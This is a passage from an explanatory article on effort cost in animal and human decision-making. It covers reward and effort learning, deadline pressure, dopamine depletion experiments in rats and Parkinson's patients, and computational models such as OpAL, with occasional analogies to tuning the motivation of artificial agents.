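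With λ at 0.12, the effort cost going into the third trial is 2.1 pellets. The lever is now worth 0.1 pellets less than the free option, so the agent takes the free pellets and never discovers that the job has become easier. An overestimate of effort can last indefinitely because the agent avoids the experience that would correct it, whereas an underestimate soon disappears because the agent keeps choosing the job. Many learning models reduce this problem by making the agent occasionally try the option that looks worse.

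### Whether people learn about effort and reward separately

*Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* adapted a task that Skvortsova and colleagues had designed. In the original experiment, healthy volunteers in a brain scanner learned by trial and error which options paid more money and which took less physical effort. The same prediction-error rule could explain both kinds of learning.

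Partly separate brain activity accompanied the two kinds of learning. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity rose with expected and actual reward, regardless of effort. In a network that included the dorsal part of the ACC, activity rose with expected and actual effort. These are correlations, so they don't show that people need this network to learn about effort.

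In a later experiment, people with Parkinson's disease did the task both on and off their dopamine medication. The medication helped them learn which options paid more but not which took less effort. This is stronger evidence for separate systems than the scans are, because the experimenters altered dopamine and only one kind of learning changed.

Other results suggest that the systems are not fully independent. *Beyond negative valence* had people learn about the reward and effort of two options at the same time, and varied reward and effort independently to separate their effects. Two weeks on an antidepressant that acts on serotonin strengthened the learning signals for both. *Anhedonia* taught reward and effort in separate blocks because earlier participants had struggled to learn them together. That may only be because it is hard to keep track of so many quantities, since the participants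 in *Beyond negative valence* performed well after careful training.

Even if people learn about effort and reward separately, they have to combine them to make a choice. The model in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* learns a reward value for each option and subtracts an effort cost to get the value of choosing it. If two options each give a reward 70 percent of the time, both have a reward value of 0.7. Subtracting their full effort costs of 0.05 and 0.44 gives choice values of 0.65 and 0.26. Such an agent can learn that a hard option is just as rewarding as an easy one and still avoid it.

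### A model that learns when effort pays

So far the job has had a fixed amount of work, but often an agent can choose how hard to try. Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti (2015), in *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, start by calculating how hard it should try:

value = r × effort / (difficulty + effort) − c × effort

The fraction is the chance of success. It is one half when effort equals difficulty, and each further unit of effort adds less to it than the one before. The size of the reward is r, and c is the cost of each unit of effort, so c does the same job as λ. The agent should keep adding effort until the next unit costs more than it adds in expected reward, which happens at:

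best effort = √(difficulty × r / c) − difficulty

With a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Difficulty | Best effort | Chance of success | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 | 68% | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 29% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As a task gets harder, the agent should put in more effort at first, then less, and eventually none. Doubling the cost to 0.4 cuts the optimal effort from 2.5 to 1.04 at a difficulty of 2.5, and from 2.07 to zero at a difficulty of 5. But reward and cost enter the formula only through their ratio, r/c, so doubling the reward as well would restore the original effort. A fixed effort cost therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on effort.

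Verguts and colleagues then built a simplified neural network that learns roughly the same behavior from experience. Its ACC learns the value of boosting and of not boosting in each situation. If the ACC chooses to boost, it activates the ventral striatum ten times as strongly, and the signal returns through other regions to the ACC. The ACC then increases the signal-to-noise ratio in the parts of the network that do the task, but it doesn't pick the answer itself.

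One simulated task is to multiply 7 by 6. The network links the problem to the correct answer, 42, with a strength of 1 and to a tempting wrong answer, 48, with a strength of 0.8. To choose an answer, it multiplies both strengths by the boost signal and then favors the stronger one. It picks 42 about 46 percent of the time when the signal is 1 and about 88 percent of the time when the signal is 10. If a correct answer earns a reward of 2, the stronger signal raises the expected reward by about 0.85, so boosting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than that.

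The network learns this by trying both options and updating their values:

value ← value + α(reward − effort cost − value)

Verguts and colleagues gave the network 150 practice trials and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. It boosted more for higher rewards and less for higher costs. It also boosted most at moderate difficulty, which is optimal according to the formula. In the formula, doubling the reward also doubles the difficulty at which effort peaks, but this didn't appear to happen in the network.

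In this model the ACC both works out whether effort is worthwhile and supplies the effort, so the model doesn't fit neatly into either the cost account or the commitment account.

The network also learns a single value with the effort cost already subtracted, rather than estimating effort separately, so it adjusts slowly if the cost changes. Suppose boosting always earns a reward of 2 at a cost of 0.2, so its learned value is 1.8. If the cost rises to 0.8, the true value drops to 1.2. With the learning rate of 0.5 that Verguts and colleagues used, the learned value would fall to 1.5 after one trial, 1.35 after two and about 1.28 after three. An agent that stored reward and effort separately could calculate 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 before its next trial. Someone who wanted to quickly make an agent less willing to work would need one that stores the two separately.

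### Mental effort

Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen extended this kind of calculation to mental effort in 2013 with their theory of the expected value of control. Control here means overriding a habit to do what the task requires. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to name the ink color instead of reading the word. The theory proposes that the ACC works out how much control is worth exerting:

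value of control = sum of (chance of each outcome with that much control × value of the outcome) − cost of that control

Suppose a person gets 60 percent of answers right with no control, 85 percent with moderate control and 95 percent with strong control, and the effort costs the equivalent of 0, 1 and 3 cents per answer. If a correct answer pays 10 cents, the three levels are worth an average of 6, 7.5 and 6.5 cents after subtracting the effort cost, so moderate control is best. If it pays 30 cents, they are worth 18, 24.5 and 25.5 cents, so strong control is best.

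An experiment by Zhang, Leng and Shenhav, which Yee (2024) describes in *Neural and Computational Mechanisms of Motivation and Decision-making*, fits this prediction. People did a timed Stroop task and were paid only if they got enough answers right, either five or eight. They put in more effort when the reward was higher and when they needed eight correct answers. But Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017) argue in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex* that the theory was still too loosely specified to make falsifiable predictions. They suggest that the model by Verguts and colleagues could serve as a detailed version of it.

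The theory assumes that control has a cost, and people often behave as if it does. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) reports six experiments in which people tended to choose the less mentally demanding course of action. *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* (Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau, 2026) reviews similar results from the N-back task, in which people see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. As N increases, people report more effort and prefer an easier version. Some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions.

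The source of the cost is less clear. Muscles use noticeably more energy when they work harder, but Otto and colleagues find no agreed explanation for why thinking should feel costly. One theory is that the cost is an opportunity cost, because concentrating on a task prevents people from thinking about anything else. But the value of daydreaming is the same whether N is 2 or 3, so this theory explains the extra cost of the harder version only if that version leaves less room to daydream.

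Another theory measures mental effort by how far people have to move from their initial expectations or habits. In the Stroop task, for example, someone might read the word 90 percent of the time out of habit, but have to name the ink color 90 percent of the time instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the distance between these two sets of probabilities, is about 2.5 bits. For someone with no habit either way, who starts at 50 percent, it is about 0.5 bits. On this theory, the same behavior would take the first person about five times as much effort. Practice could then make the same task less effortful by changing the person's habits.

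In a third theory, different tasks use the same mental resources, so people have to hold other tasks back to avoid interference. Otto and colleagues point out that the cost should then grow the longer someone holds a task in mind. People do prefer memory tasks with frequent updates to ones where they have to hold the same contents for longer. Of the three theories, this one comes closest to describing a natural limit on persistence.

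### Learning to like effort

The cost of effort can also fall because the agent learns to value effort itself, which the psychologist Robert Eisenberger called learned industriousness. If reward repeatedly follows hard work, the feeling of working hard takes on some of the reward's value, much as a sound does when food regularly follows it.

This could make an effort cost negative. Suppose an agent starts with an effort cost of 0.1 pellets per press. It also learns to value pressing itself, and each time hard work earns a reward, that value, starting from zero, moves halfway toward 0.15 pellets per press. After one reward the value is 0.075, so the net cost is 0.025. After two it is 0.1125 and the net cost is −0.0125, so the agent would rather make twenty presses than ten for the same food.

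*Effort paradox redux* (Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders, 2025) lists learned industriousness among several reasons why people sometimes value effort. Another is that people may justify hard work afterward by deciding that the result was worth more. Experiments by Clay and colleagues and by Kraus and colleagues, cited in *Interest and effort in learning and performance*, suggest that learning from rewards on one task can make people more willing to put effort into another. But to show that people have learned to value effort, an experimenter has to reward them for trying hard and not just for succeeding. Otherwise they may only have become more confident of succeeding.

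A person could also like effort afterward and still not want to do it the next time. Marcowski, Bialaszek and Winkielman (2025) had people choose between money and an item that came with a certain amount of stair climbing. Among people who had experienced the real effort and could see the real item, more climbing lowered the item's value before the climb and raised it afterward.

### Working harder under a deadline

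People may also choose more effort without having learned to like it. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of goals, each with a limit of eight trials. On every trial, participants chose between a harder squeeze of a hand grip for fewer coins and an easier squeeze for more. The harder squeeze moved them further toward the goal. They kept the coins from those eight trials only if they reached the goal in time.

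Pisauro and colleagues define deadline pressure as the work remaining divided by the time remaining. If a goal requires 40 units of progress in eight trials, the pressure starts at 5. Someone who makes only 12 units in the first four trials has 28 left for the last four, so the pressure rises to 7. If they reach the goal early, the pressure drops to zero.

People chose the harder squeeze more often as the pressure rose. The 30 participants in the first experiment also did an ordinary effort task with no goal or deadline, and there they avoided effort as usual. In a model fitted to their choices, effort clearly lowered the value of rewards in the ordinary task but had almost no such effect under the deadline. After a squeeze produced less progress than expected, people chose the harder option more often. An agent that behaved like this would try harder after a setback, at least while it could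 still finish.

In the first experiment, people were also more likely to choose the harder option when it required more effort. The same happened in an online version with button presses, but not in a laboratory repeat of the first experiment. The effect of pressure appeared in all three.

The effort may still have been a cost. Suppose someone has 20 coins at stake and a harder squeeze raises their chance of reaching the goal from 40 to 60 percent, which adds 4 coins of expected reward. Even if the harder squeeze pays two coins less and the extra effort costs the equivalent of another coin, it is still the better choice. The reward for effort has gone up, but the cost of that effort could be the same as before.

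An experimenter could check this with a variation on the equal-effort control, offering two squeezes that make the same progress but require different amounts of effort. If people under pressure chose the easier squeeze, effort would still be a cost to them. Pisauro and colleagues found brain activity that tracked effort as a cost once people had reached the goal. This hints that effort is still a cost under pressure, because a lasting taste for effort probably wouldn't disappear that quickly.

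### Is effort costly in itself?

*Do people really avoid effort?* (André et al., 2026) argues that people dislike wasting effort, not effort itself. The paper is an opinion piece based on earlier research and contains no new experiment, though the Neuroscience News headline, "Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion", makes the claim sound like a finding.

In a summary published by Neuroscience News, André gives two main arguments. The first is that an inborn dislike of effort should appear early in life, but doesn't seem to. Ten-month-old babies try harder after watching an adult persevere with a difficult task, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. The second is that adults and animals prefer the easiest option only when the rewards are the same, and will work harder if the benefits justify it. André compares effort to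 money, which people are willing to spend on something worthwhile.

The second argument is compatible with an effort cost. If climbing reduces a reward's value to a rat by one pellet, the rat will still climb for four pellets instead of walking to two. Even people who spend money willingly prefer to pay less for the same thing, so effort would still be subtracted from the reward if it were a neutral cost. The argument about smiling has a different weakness, since the children smiled after they had succeeded. The stair-climbing experiment showed that effort can lower the value of a result beforehand and raise it afterward.

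Substantial evidence also indicates that mental effort usually feels bad. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* summarizes an analysis of 358 tasks and 4,670 people. More mentally demanding tasks were strongly associated with unpleasant feelings, regardless of people's education, their experience, or how well their skills suited the task. The association was slightly weaker in Asia than in Europe and North America, so culture may have some influence. But demanding tasks also tend to involve more failure and frustration, so the association alone can't show that the effort itself was unpleasant.

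The idea that people avoid wasted effort is older than André's paper. Otto and colleagues describe motivational intensity theory, in which people put in as much effort as a task demands, provided success is important enough to justify it. Measurements of the heart and circulation support this, showing the most effort when a task is difficult but still possible. Verguts and colleagues predict much the same pattern with a calculation that uses an ordinary effort cost. Experiments on how hard people try therefore can't easily show whether people dislike effort or merely avoid wasting it.

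Whether effort is costly in itself or only because it means giving up other opportunities affects an agent's choices mainly when it has nothing better to do with its effort. In that case, the agent should still prefer the easier of two ways to the same reward if effort is costly in itself, but should have no preference if the only cost is lost opportunities.

### Separating the estimate from the price

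In this scheme, effort cost is the expected effort multiplied by the effort price. An agent that expects ten presses at 0.1 pellets each has an effort cost of one pellet. The cost doubles if the agent learns to expect twenty presses or if the price rises to 0.2 pellets. Either change makes the agent less willing to press, and an observer who saw only that job couldn't tell which had happened.

A second job can show whether the agent's estimate of the first job has changed or the price of a press has. Suppose the agent also knows of a job that takes twenty presses, which cost two pellets at the original price. If only its estimate for the first job has changed, the second job still costs two pellets. If the price has doubled, the second job costs four, and the agent will become less willing to do that one too. Making the agent do the first job a few times will correct an overestimate of the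 work, but it won't undo a higher price.

When people are asked how much effort they expect a goal to take, their answers can depend on what is at stake. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more effortful actions* found that people expected to use more energy to reach more valuable goals. One proposed explanation is that people partly confuse the effort a goal requires with the most effort they would be willing to spend on it. Suppose a route takes 10 units of energy and someone would be willing to spend 20. If their estimate gives the first number a weight of four fifths and the second a weight of one fifth, it comes to 12. If a larger reward makes them willing to spend 40 on the same route, the estimate rises to 16.

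A more reliable way to measure an agent's effort penalty is to offer it options with equal rewards, waiting times and progress, and tell it exactly how much work each one takes so that it doesn't have to estimate. An agent with a positive penalty should choose less work, and one with a penalty of zero should have no preference. An agent that consistently chooses more work has a negative penalty, perhaps because its training rewarded effort.

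## Raising and lowering dopamine

An engineer could change an artificial agent's effort cost by changing a number. The closest equivalent in an animal is to change its dopamine. Rats that lose dopamine become less willing to work, and drugs that raise it can get them working again. Researchers disagree about why. The explanation matters to anyone copying the mechanism, because dopamine also affects learning, movement and risk-taking.

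### Removing dopamine from the accumbens

In the test with a lever and free chow, rats press less and eat more chow after the toxin 6-hydroxydopamine destroys the dopamine fibers in their accumbens. Salamone and Correa report the same change after experimenters inject the accumbens with a drug that blocks either D1 or D2 receptors, the two main types of dopamine receptor. Removing or blocking dopamine in the dorsal striatum, which lies above the accumbens, doesn't have this effect.

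Losing dopamine affects rats more when food takes more work. It barely changes how much they press when every press earns a pellet. The effect is much larger when a pellet takes 5 or 16 presses, and when it takes 64 or 300, they press drastically less.

A higher effort cost per press would produce this pattern. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 and each press has an effort cost of 0.01. Sixty-four presses then have a total cost of 0.64, which leaves a net value of 0.36, so the rat should press. If losing dopamine triples the cost per press to 0.03, the total rises to 1.92, which is more than the pellet is worth, so the rat should stop. When a pellet takes only one press, the net value falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, so the rat should still press.

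*A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* (Morita and Kato, 2018) describes two T-maze experiments that Salamone's laboratory published in 1994 and 1996. After an injection of 6-hydroxydopamine into the accumbens, the rats did 30 trials a day, five days a week, for three weeks, or about 450 trials in total. In the 1994 experiment, the injected rats had 20 to 24 percent as much dopamine in the accumbens as the control rats.

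These rats switched from the large reward behind the barrier to the small reward in the open arm, and the change lasted. When the maze had no barrier, they still chose the larger reward. When the open arm was empty, they climbed the barrier slightly less often for a while and then recovered. They were also slower to start each trial at first, with or without a barrier. But they regained their speed while still avoiding the barrier, so slowness can't explain their choices.

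The effect appears in monkeys as well as rodents. Salamone and Correa report that experimenters used a virus to silence the pathway from the midbrain to the accumbens. The monkeys became less likely to choose the option that took more effort, but they learned from rewards just as well as before.

### Tetrabenazine and its reversal

Toxins do permanent damage, so many experimenters now use tetrabenazine, which lowers dopamine temporarily. It blocks a protein that loads dopamine into storage inside neurons, and enzymes then break down the dopamine left outside storage. The same protein stores serotonin and noradrenaline, but dopamine in rats is more sensitive to the drug. In one study, 1 mg per kilogram of body weight cut dopamine in the striatum by about 75 percent, but serotonin and noradrenaline by only 15 to 30 percent. It took ten times that dose to lower serotonin as much as dopamine.

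At doses between 0.25 and 1 mg per kilogram, rats press less and eat more chow. At the highest of these doses, they spend as much total time pressing for food and eating chow as untreated rats do, but they spend more of that time eating chow. The drug doesn't change their preference for sucrose, their reactions to its taste or how much chocolate they eat in a binge, so it seems unlikely that they simply enjoy food less.

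Drugs that raise dopamine can reverse the effect. Periche-Tomas and colleagues include the antidepressant bupropion and the stimulants methylphenidate, modafinil and lisdexamfetamine in their list of drugs that get rats on tetrabenazine working again. Drugs that act on serotonin or noradrenaline don't reverse the effect. Since tetrabenazine lowers all three chemicals, this is good evidence that low dopamine causes the reluctance to work.

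Experimenters can also restore effort by acting on the neurons that receive dopamine. Neurons in the striatum with D2 receptors often also have receptors for adenosine, a chemical that opposes dopamine's effect. The drug MSX-3 blocks these adenosine receptors and gets rats pressing again after tetrabenazine or after drugs that block D2 receptors. Caffeine is a weaker and less selective adenosine blocker. In principle, acting on adenosine receptors could change an animal's willingness to work without changing its dopamine supply.

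Some experiments have gone beyond reversing a deficit and made healthy animals work harder than usual. Activating dopamine neurons in the midbrain made rats press more for sucrose on a progressive ratio, and adding D2 receptors to the accumbens made adult mice work harder for food without eating more of it. The results with drugs are less consistent. *Intersection of effort and risk*, a review from 2013, cites one experiment in which amphetamine shifted rats toward harder options with larger rewards and another with conflicting results.

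The standard rodent task responds little to dopamine-raising drugs given on their own, and its design may be part of the reason. A healthy rat in this task already gets most of its food by pressing, so it has little room to press more. *Effort, timing and choice* (Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new task, developed because of this weak response, in which dopamine drugs shift effort in both directions.

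### Parkinson's disease and mental effort

Parkinson's disease provides the clearest evidence in people. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that patients who are off their dopamine medication choose easier options, respond with less force and are less inclined to take part in tasks that require sustained physical effort. Many also suffer from apathy, a loss of initiative and interest. The medication can make patients less likely to avoid demanding mental tasks too, even when there is no reward for doing them.

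Brain scans only partly support a direct link between dopamine loss and apathy. In the grip study from the first section, patients who had lost more dopamine terminals in the putamen, part of the dorsal striatum, tended to squeeze less hard, especially for small rewards. One study found fewer of these terminals in patients who became apathetic within two years of diagnosis, but another found no difference. The patients may have been at different stages of the disease, or the studies may have measured apathy differently.

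*Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Westbrook and colleagues. Healthy people chose between mental tasks that varied in difficulty and pay, and a brain scan measured their capacity to make dopamine. Those with a greater capacity responded more strongly to increases in a harder task's value when its benefits outweighed its costs, and less strongly when its costs outweighed its benefits.

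Methylphenidate produced the same pattern in people who started with low dopamine. It changed which tasks they were willing to do, although it is often described as a way to improve concentration. The drug also raises noradrenaline, so the result doesn't isolate dopamine. But sulpiride, which mainly blocks D2 receptors, had a similar effect on willingness. Blocking these receptors makes rats work less, but Periche-Tomas and colleagues think sulpiride mostly blocked the ones that neurons use to limit their own dopamine release, and so raised dopamine.

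In one direct comparison in rodents, lowering dopamine signaling made the animals less willing to do physical work but no less willing to do mental work. That appears to conflict with the human results. Periche-Tomas and colleagues suspect that the experiments account for the difference, because mental effort may depend more on dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and the ACC, which the experimenters hadn't targeted. If so, there may be no single place in the brain where changing dopamine alters willingness to do every kind of work.

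### What dopamine might be changing

A rat that avoids hard work after losing dopamine may be weighing costs more heavily or benefits less heavily. It may have less vigor, so every job takes longer. Or it may have failed to update its learned estimate of what the job is worth.

The first two explanations are especially hard to tell apart. In the earlier example, tripling the effort cost of a press made 64 presses not worth doing. Cutting the value of the pellet to a third would also have made them not worth doing, since 0.33 − 0.64 = −0.31, while a single press would still be worthwhile, at 0.33 − 0.01 = 0.32. Either explanation therefore fits the finding that dopamine loss matters more at higher ratios.

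Choices between options that take equal work better show whether dopamine changes the weight on benefits or on effort costs. Animals choose more consistently when the options differ more in value. If low dopamine reduced the weight on benefits, a rat should choose four pellets over two less reliably when both take the same work. If it only increased the weight on effort costs, the rat should choose just as reliably as before. Salamone and Correa cite an experiment in which haloperidol, a D2 blocker, changed choices about effort at doses that didn't affect choices based only on reward. That favors a change in the weight on effort costs, at least for D2 receptors. Periche-Tomas and colleagues interpret the human results with methylphenidate as mainly a change in the weight on benefits.

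Frank describes an experiment that counts against an explanation based purely on vigor. Whenever an animal moved unusually fast or slowly, the experimenters activated neurons in its striatum that carry either D1 or D2 receptors. Activating D1 neurons made the animals repeat whichever speed had come just before, whereas it should have sped them up if these neurons simply drove faster movement. Activating D2 neurons made the animals avoid the preceding speed, so they sped up if the activation had followed slow movements. The animals seem to have learned from the activation which movements to repeat.

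### The opponent model

In Frank's explanation, D1 neurons learn the benefits of each action and D2 neurons learn its costs. Dopamine excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons, so a rise in dopamine makes benefits count for more and costs count for less.

Anne Collins and Frank turned this idea into a model called OpAL, short for opponent actor learning, in 2014. The strength of an action is:

strength = β(1 + ρ)G − β(1 − ρ)N

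G is the learned benefit, N is the learned cost, and ρ is the dopamine level during the choice, with zero as the midpoint. β controls how consistently the agent chooses the stronger action.

Suppose a hard option has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4, and an easy option has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 0.5. With β at 1, the model gives these results:

| Dopamine level (ρ) | Strength of the hard option | Strength of the easy option | Hard choices |
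|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 × 5 − 1.5 × 4 = −3.5 | 0.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 2% |
| 0 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 5.5 | 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 | 94% |

The last column uses a standard rule in which the odds of choosing the hard option are *e* raised to the difference between the two strengths. The preference changes at a ρ of about 0.08, although the agent has learned nothing new about either option.

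The effort price, which is the weight of a unit of cost relative to a unit of benefit, is (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). It is 3 when ρ is −0.5, 1 when ρ is zero and 1/3 when ρ is 0.5. Dopamine changes both weights at once, which could explain why some experiments seem to show a change in benefits and others a change in costs. The formula also passes the equal-effort control, because when both options have a cost of 4, the one with the benefit of 5 is stronger at each of these dopamine levels.

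The agent learns G and N from the same prediction errors, but in opposite directions:

G ← G + αG × error  
N ← N − αN × error

Because each update is multiplied by the current value, a weight changes faster as it grows and more slowly as it shrinks. If G and N both start at 1 and α is 0.1, two errors of +1 raise G to 1.1 and then 1.21, and lower N to 0.9 and then 0.81. Over many trials, G becomes good at telling apart actions that are usually rewarded, and N at telling apart actions that usually aren't.

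This leads to the unusual prediction that people on dopamine-raising medication will be better at telling an option that pays off 80 percent of the time from ones that pay off 70 or 60 percent, but worse at telling 20 percent from 30 or 40 percent. Frank says experiments have confirmed this more than ten times. The effect appears even if people take the drug after they have finished learning, so at least part of it must come from how they weigh what they already know.

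The model fits less well with the location of the effect in rats. Frank's account of how the striatum chooses between actions applies mainly to the dorsal striatum, but rats switch from pressing a lever to eating chow when they lose dopamine in the accumbens, not when they lose it in the dorsal striatum. Frank argues that the same kind of circuit recurs across the striatum, but acknowledges that some accumbens experiments don't fit the division into benefits and costs.

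### Avoiding work without an effort cost

Morita and Kato explain the T-maze results without any effort cost. In their model, dopamine carries only prediction errors about reward, and the barrier is just one more step between the rat and the food. The error at each step is:

error = reward obtained + value of the next action − value of the last action

The rat uses these errors to learn the value of each action, starting with those nearest the food and working backward. In the model, learned values also fade by 1 percent at every step, so the rat needs continual prediction errors to maintain them. Losing dopamine cuts each correction to a quarter of its normal size, so the values fall.

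A simplified calculation shows why the barrier matters. Suppose a healthy rat carries 90 percent of a reward's value back over each step, but a rat without enough dopamine carries back only 45 percent. The large reward, worth 1, is two steps from the junction because of the barrier. The small reward, worth 0.5, is one step away.

| Layout of the maze | Healthy rat: large, small | Low-dopamine rat: large, small |
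|---|---|---|
| Barrier in front of the large reward | 0.81, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| No barriers | 0.90, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.23 |
| Barriers in both arms | 0.81, 0.41 | 0.20, 0.10 |

A rat with low dopamine prefers the small reward only when the barrier is in front of the large one, because the damage to its dopamine system reduces the large reward's value twice. The model reproduces the results of the controls that seemed to show a change in effort cost, even though it includes no effort cost.

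The full simulations reproduced the rats' switch to the easy arm and their preference for the larger reward when the maze had no barriers. But when the other arm was empty, the simulated rats lost much of their preference for climbing and never regained it, whereas the real rats recovered. The simulated rats also stayed slow, unlike the real ones.

To fix this mismatch, Morita and Kato assumed that another brain region gradually compensates for the damage by doubling the signal for each reward. The model then matched the real rats' choices well, though its simulated rats still recovered less speed. Some studies have found higher activity in that region about three weeks after damage to dopamine neurons, but others found no change or a decrease. The studies that found an increase had injected the toxin outside the accumbens. Since Morita and Kato added the assumption after seeing the mismatch,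 the better fit is only modest evidence for their model.

Treating effort as extra steps has some support. Salamone and Correa say that requiring more presses clearly increases the effect of dopamine loss, but that it isn't clear whether making each press heavier does. A model that counts actions rather than physical exertion would predict this. But a model in which dopamine matters only through learned values can't easily explain why some drugs change choices immediately, after learning has finished. In healthy people, two weeks on pramipexole, a drug that mimics dopamine, improved learning from gains, apparently because their learned values faded less. So the brain may use dopamine both to maintain an action's learned value and to weigh that value when choosing.

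### Whether dopamine signals effort

Mark Walton, who ran several of the ACC lesion experiments, and Sebastien Bouret argued in 2019 that dopamine mainly signals future reward and is much less sensitive to the work an animal is about to do.

An experiment that Morita and Kato simulate separated the effects of reward and effort. Rats saw cues that differed in either the number of pellets they would earn or the number of presses required, while the other stayed the same. Dopamine release in the accumbens rose with the number of pellets, but it didn't reflect the number of presses unless that number was unusually low. The rats' choices showed that they nevertheless knew how the options differed in the presses required.

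This is compatible with the finding that lowering dopamine makes rats avoid work. In the opponent formula, ρ changes how much a cost counts but carries no information about how large the cost is. An experimenter who recorded ρ while the agent considered different jobs could therefore find that it did not vary with the effort required, and wrongly conclude that ρ had nothing to do with effort.

Noradrenaline may be more directly linked to effort. In *Pharmacological evidence for the implication of noradrenaline in effort*, Borderies, Bornert and colleagues (2020) had monkeys choose between different amounts of fluid that required different amounts of force on a grip. After a dose of clonidine, which lowers noradrenaline, the monkeys squeezed less hard, and the force required influenced their choices more, while the size of the reward mattered as much as before. This pattern would be expected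 if clonidine raised the effort cost. However, noradrenaline drugs don't restore effort in rats given tetrabenazine, so low noradrenaline and low dopamine may reduce effort in different ways.

### Dopamine after hard work

Dopamine does seem to reflect the work an animal has already done, though Walton and Bouret's argument is about work it has yet to do. In *Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025), mice poked their noses into a port for a small amount of sucrose. The reward was always the same, but sometimes it took one or a few pokes and sometimes as many as 50. The harder a mouse had worked, the more dopamine its accumbens released when the reward came.

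Neir Eshel, who led the study, described the experiments to Weiler in the podcast interview *Will work for dopamine*. In one, the reward was a pulse of light that made dopamine fibers in the accumbens release dopamine directly. The same pulse released more dopamine after harder work, which suggests that something near the fibers was amplifying the release. The experimenters then blocked about a dozen types of receptor, one at a time. Only blocking nicotinic receptors, which respond to acetylcholine, removed the extra dopamine.

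Acetylcholine from neurons in the accumbens rose first, and dopamine peaked about 400 milliseconds later. SFARI's *Acetylcholine Helps Dopamine Reward Hard Work* reports that disrupting the acetylcholine signal made mice less willing to work as the task got harder, but they still collected sucrose that took little work.

The extra dopamine counteracts an effort cost. Suppose the dopamine response to the same reward is 1 after one poke and 1.5 after 50. A mouse that learned directly from this response would come to value the reward 50% more when it took 50 pokes. This could be how animals come to like effort, as in learned industriousness. An engineer who copied this mechanism would risk building an agent that became more persistent each time its persistence was rewarded.

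The acetylcholine may also help an animal while it is still working. *Accumbens cholinergic interneurons dynamically promote dopamine release and enable motivation* (2023) found that these neurons became increasingly active as rats approached a reward, while dopamine also rose. Blocking nicotinic receptors in the accumbens interfered with the approach. Mice that stop working after a nicotinic blocker may therefore lack motivation during the work, stronger learning afterward, or both.

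Acetylcholine can either raise or limit dopamine release. Yanfeng Zhang and Stephanie Cragg found that the neurons that release acetylcholine limit dopamine release in the striatum, according to the University of Oxford. *Thalamus orchestrates local acetylcholine-dependent dopamine release in the learning striatum* (2026) suggests that the effect depends on the region and on what the animal has learned. As animals practiced staying on a rotating rod, acetylcholine became better able to trigger dopamine release in parts of the striatum, but the experimenters saw no acetylcholine-triggered release in the dorsolateral striatum.

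Dopamine's effects may also depend on timing. Neuroscience News' *Acetylcholine Decides Dopamine's Role* describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues, who measured dopamine and acetylcholine in the dorsomedial striatum of rats making decisions. Dopamine contributed either to learning or to the vigor of a movement, depending on acetylcholine activity at the time. If that is right, the same amount of dopamine can have different effects within a few moments, and a drug that raises or lowers dopamine all day will change both learning and vigor.

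### Side effects

Doctors prescribe tetrabenazine for Huntington's disease and for tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movement. Some patients who take it become tired, apathetic or depressed, which is probably the human equivalent of the rats' reluctance to work. Patients can't limit this effect to the goals they would be better off giving up.

The effects of lowering dopamine signaling can also build up. Frank describes experiments in which animals given a D2 blocker in the same place day after day moved more slowly each time, but only in that place. On the opponent model, the drug makes D2 neurons more active, so they learn more about costs and become more active still. In related experiments on motor skills, the impairment outlasted the drug. Similarly, if an engineer temporarily raised an agent's sensitivity to costs while it was still learning, the agent could continue to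 avoid certain tasks after the setting returned to normal.

Raising dopamine makes people and animals more willing to take risks. Healthy people who take levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, gamble more when they stand to gain, though not when they stand to lose. The opponent formula treats risk much as it treats effort. If the option with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 4 were a gamble instead of a hard climb, raising ρ from −0.5 to 0.5 would still increase the agent's choice of it from 2 to 94 percent. Raising ρ to get more work out of an agent would therefore also make it more reckless, and lowering ρ would make it both less persistent and more cautious.

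The most serious example is the impulse-control disorders that some people develop on dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Patients with no history of such problems may start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, sometimes seriously harming themselves and their families. One of these drugs, pramipexole, gets rats with dopamine damage working again, and in a large trial it relieved depression that other treatments hadn't helped. A doctor can prescribe it to restore a patient's motivation, but can't choose which goals the patient will then pursue.

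## Putting a cost on time

An effort cost depends on how much work an agent does, but not on how long it takes. An agent that took one easy step an hour would incur almost no cost and could pursue the same goal for years. An opportunity cost would also increase with the time spent. Models of animal behavior predict that a higher cost of time makes an agent stop sooner but also work faster. A designer who wanted a less driven system would want only the first effect.

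### How fast to work

Earlier learning models covered which action an animal chooses but not how quickly it acts. *Tonic dopamine* (Niv, Daw and colleagues, 2006) added the choice of speed. Its simulated rat chooses both an action, such as pressing a lever or grooming, and how long to take over it.

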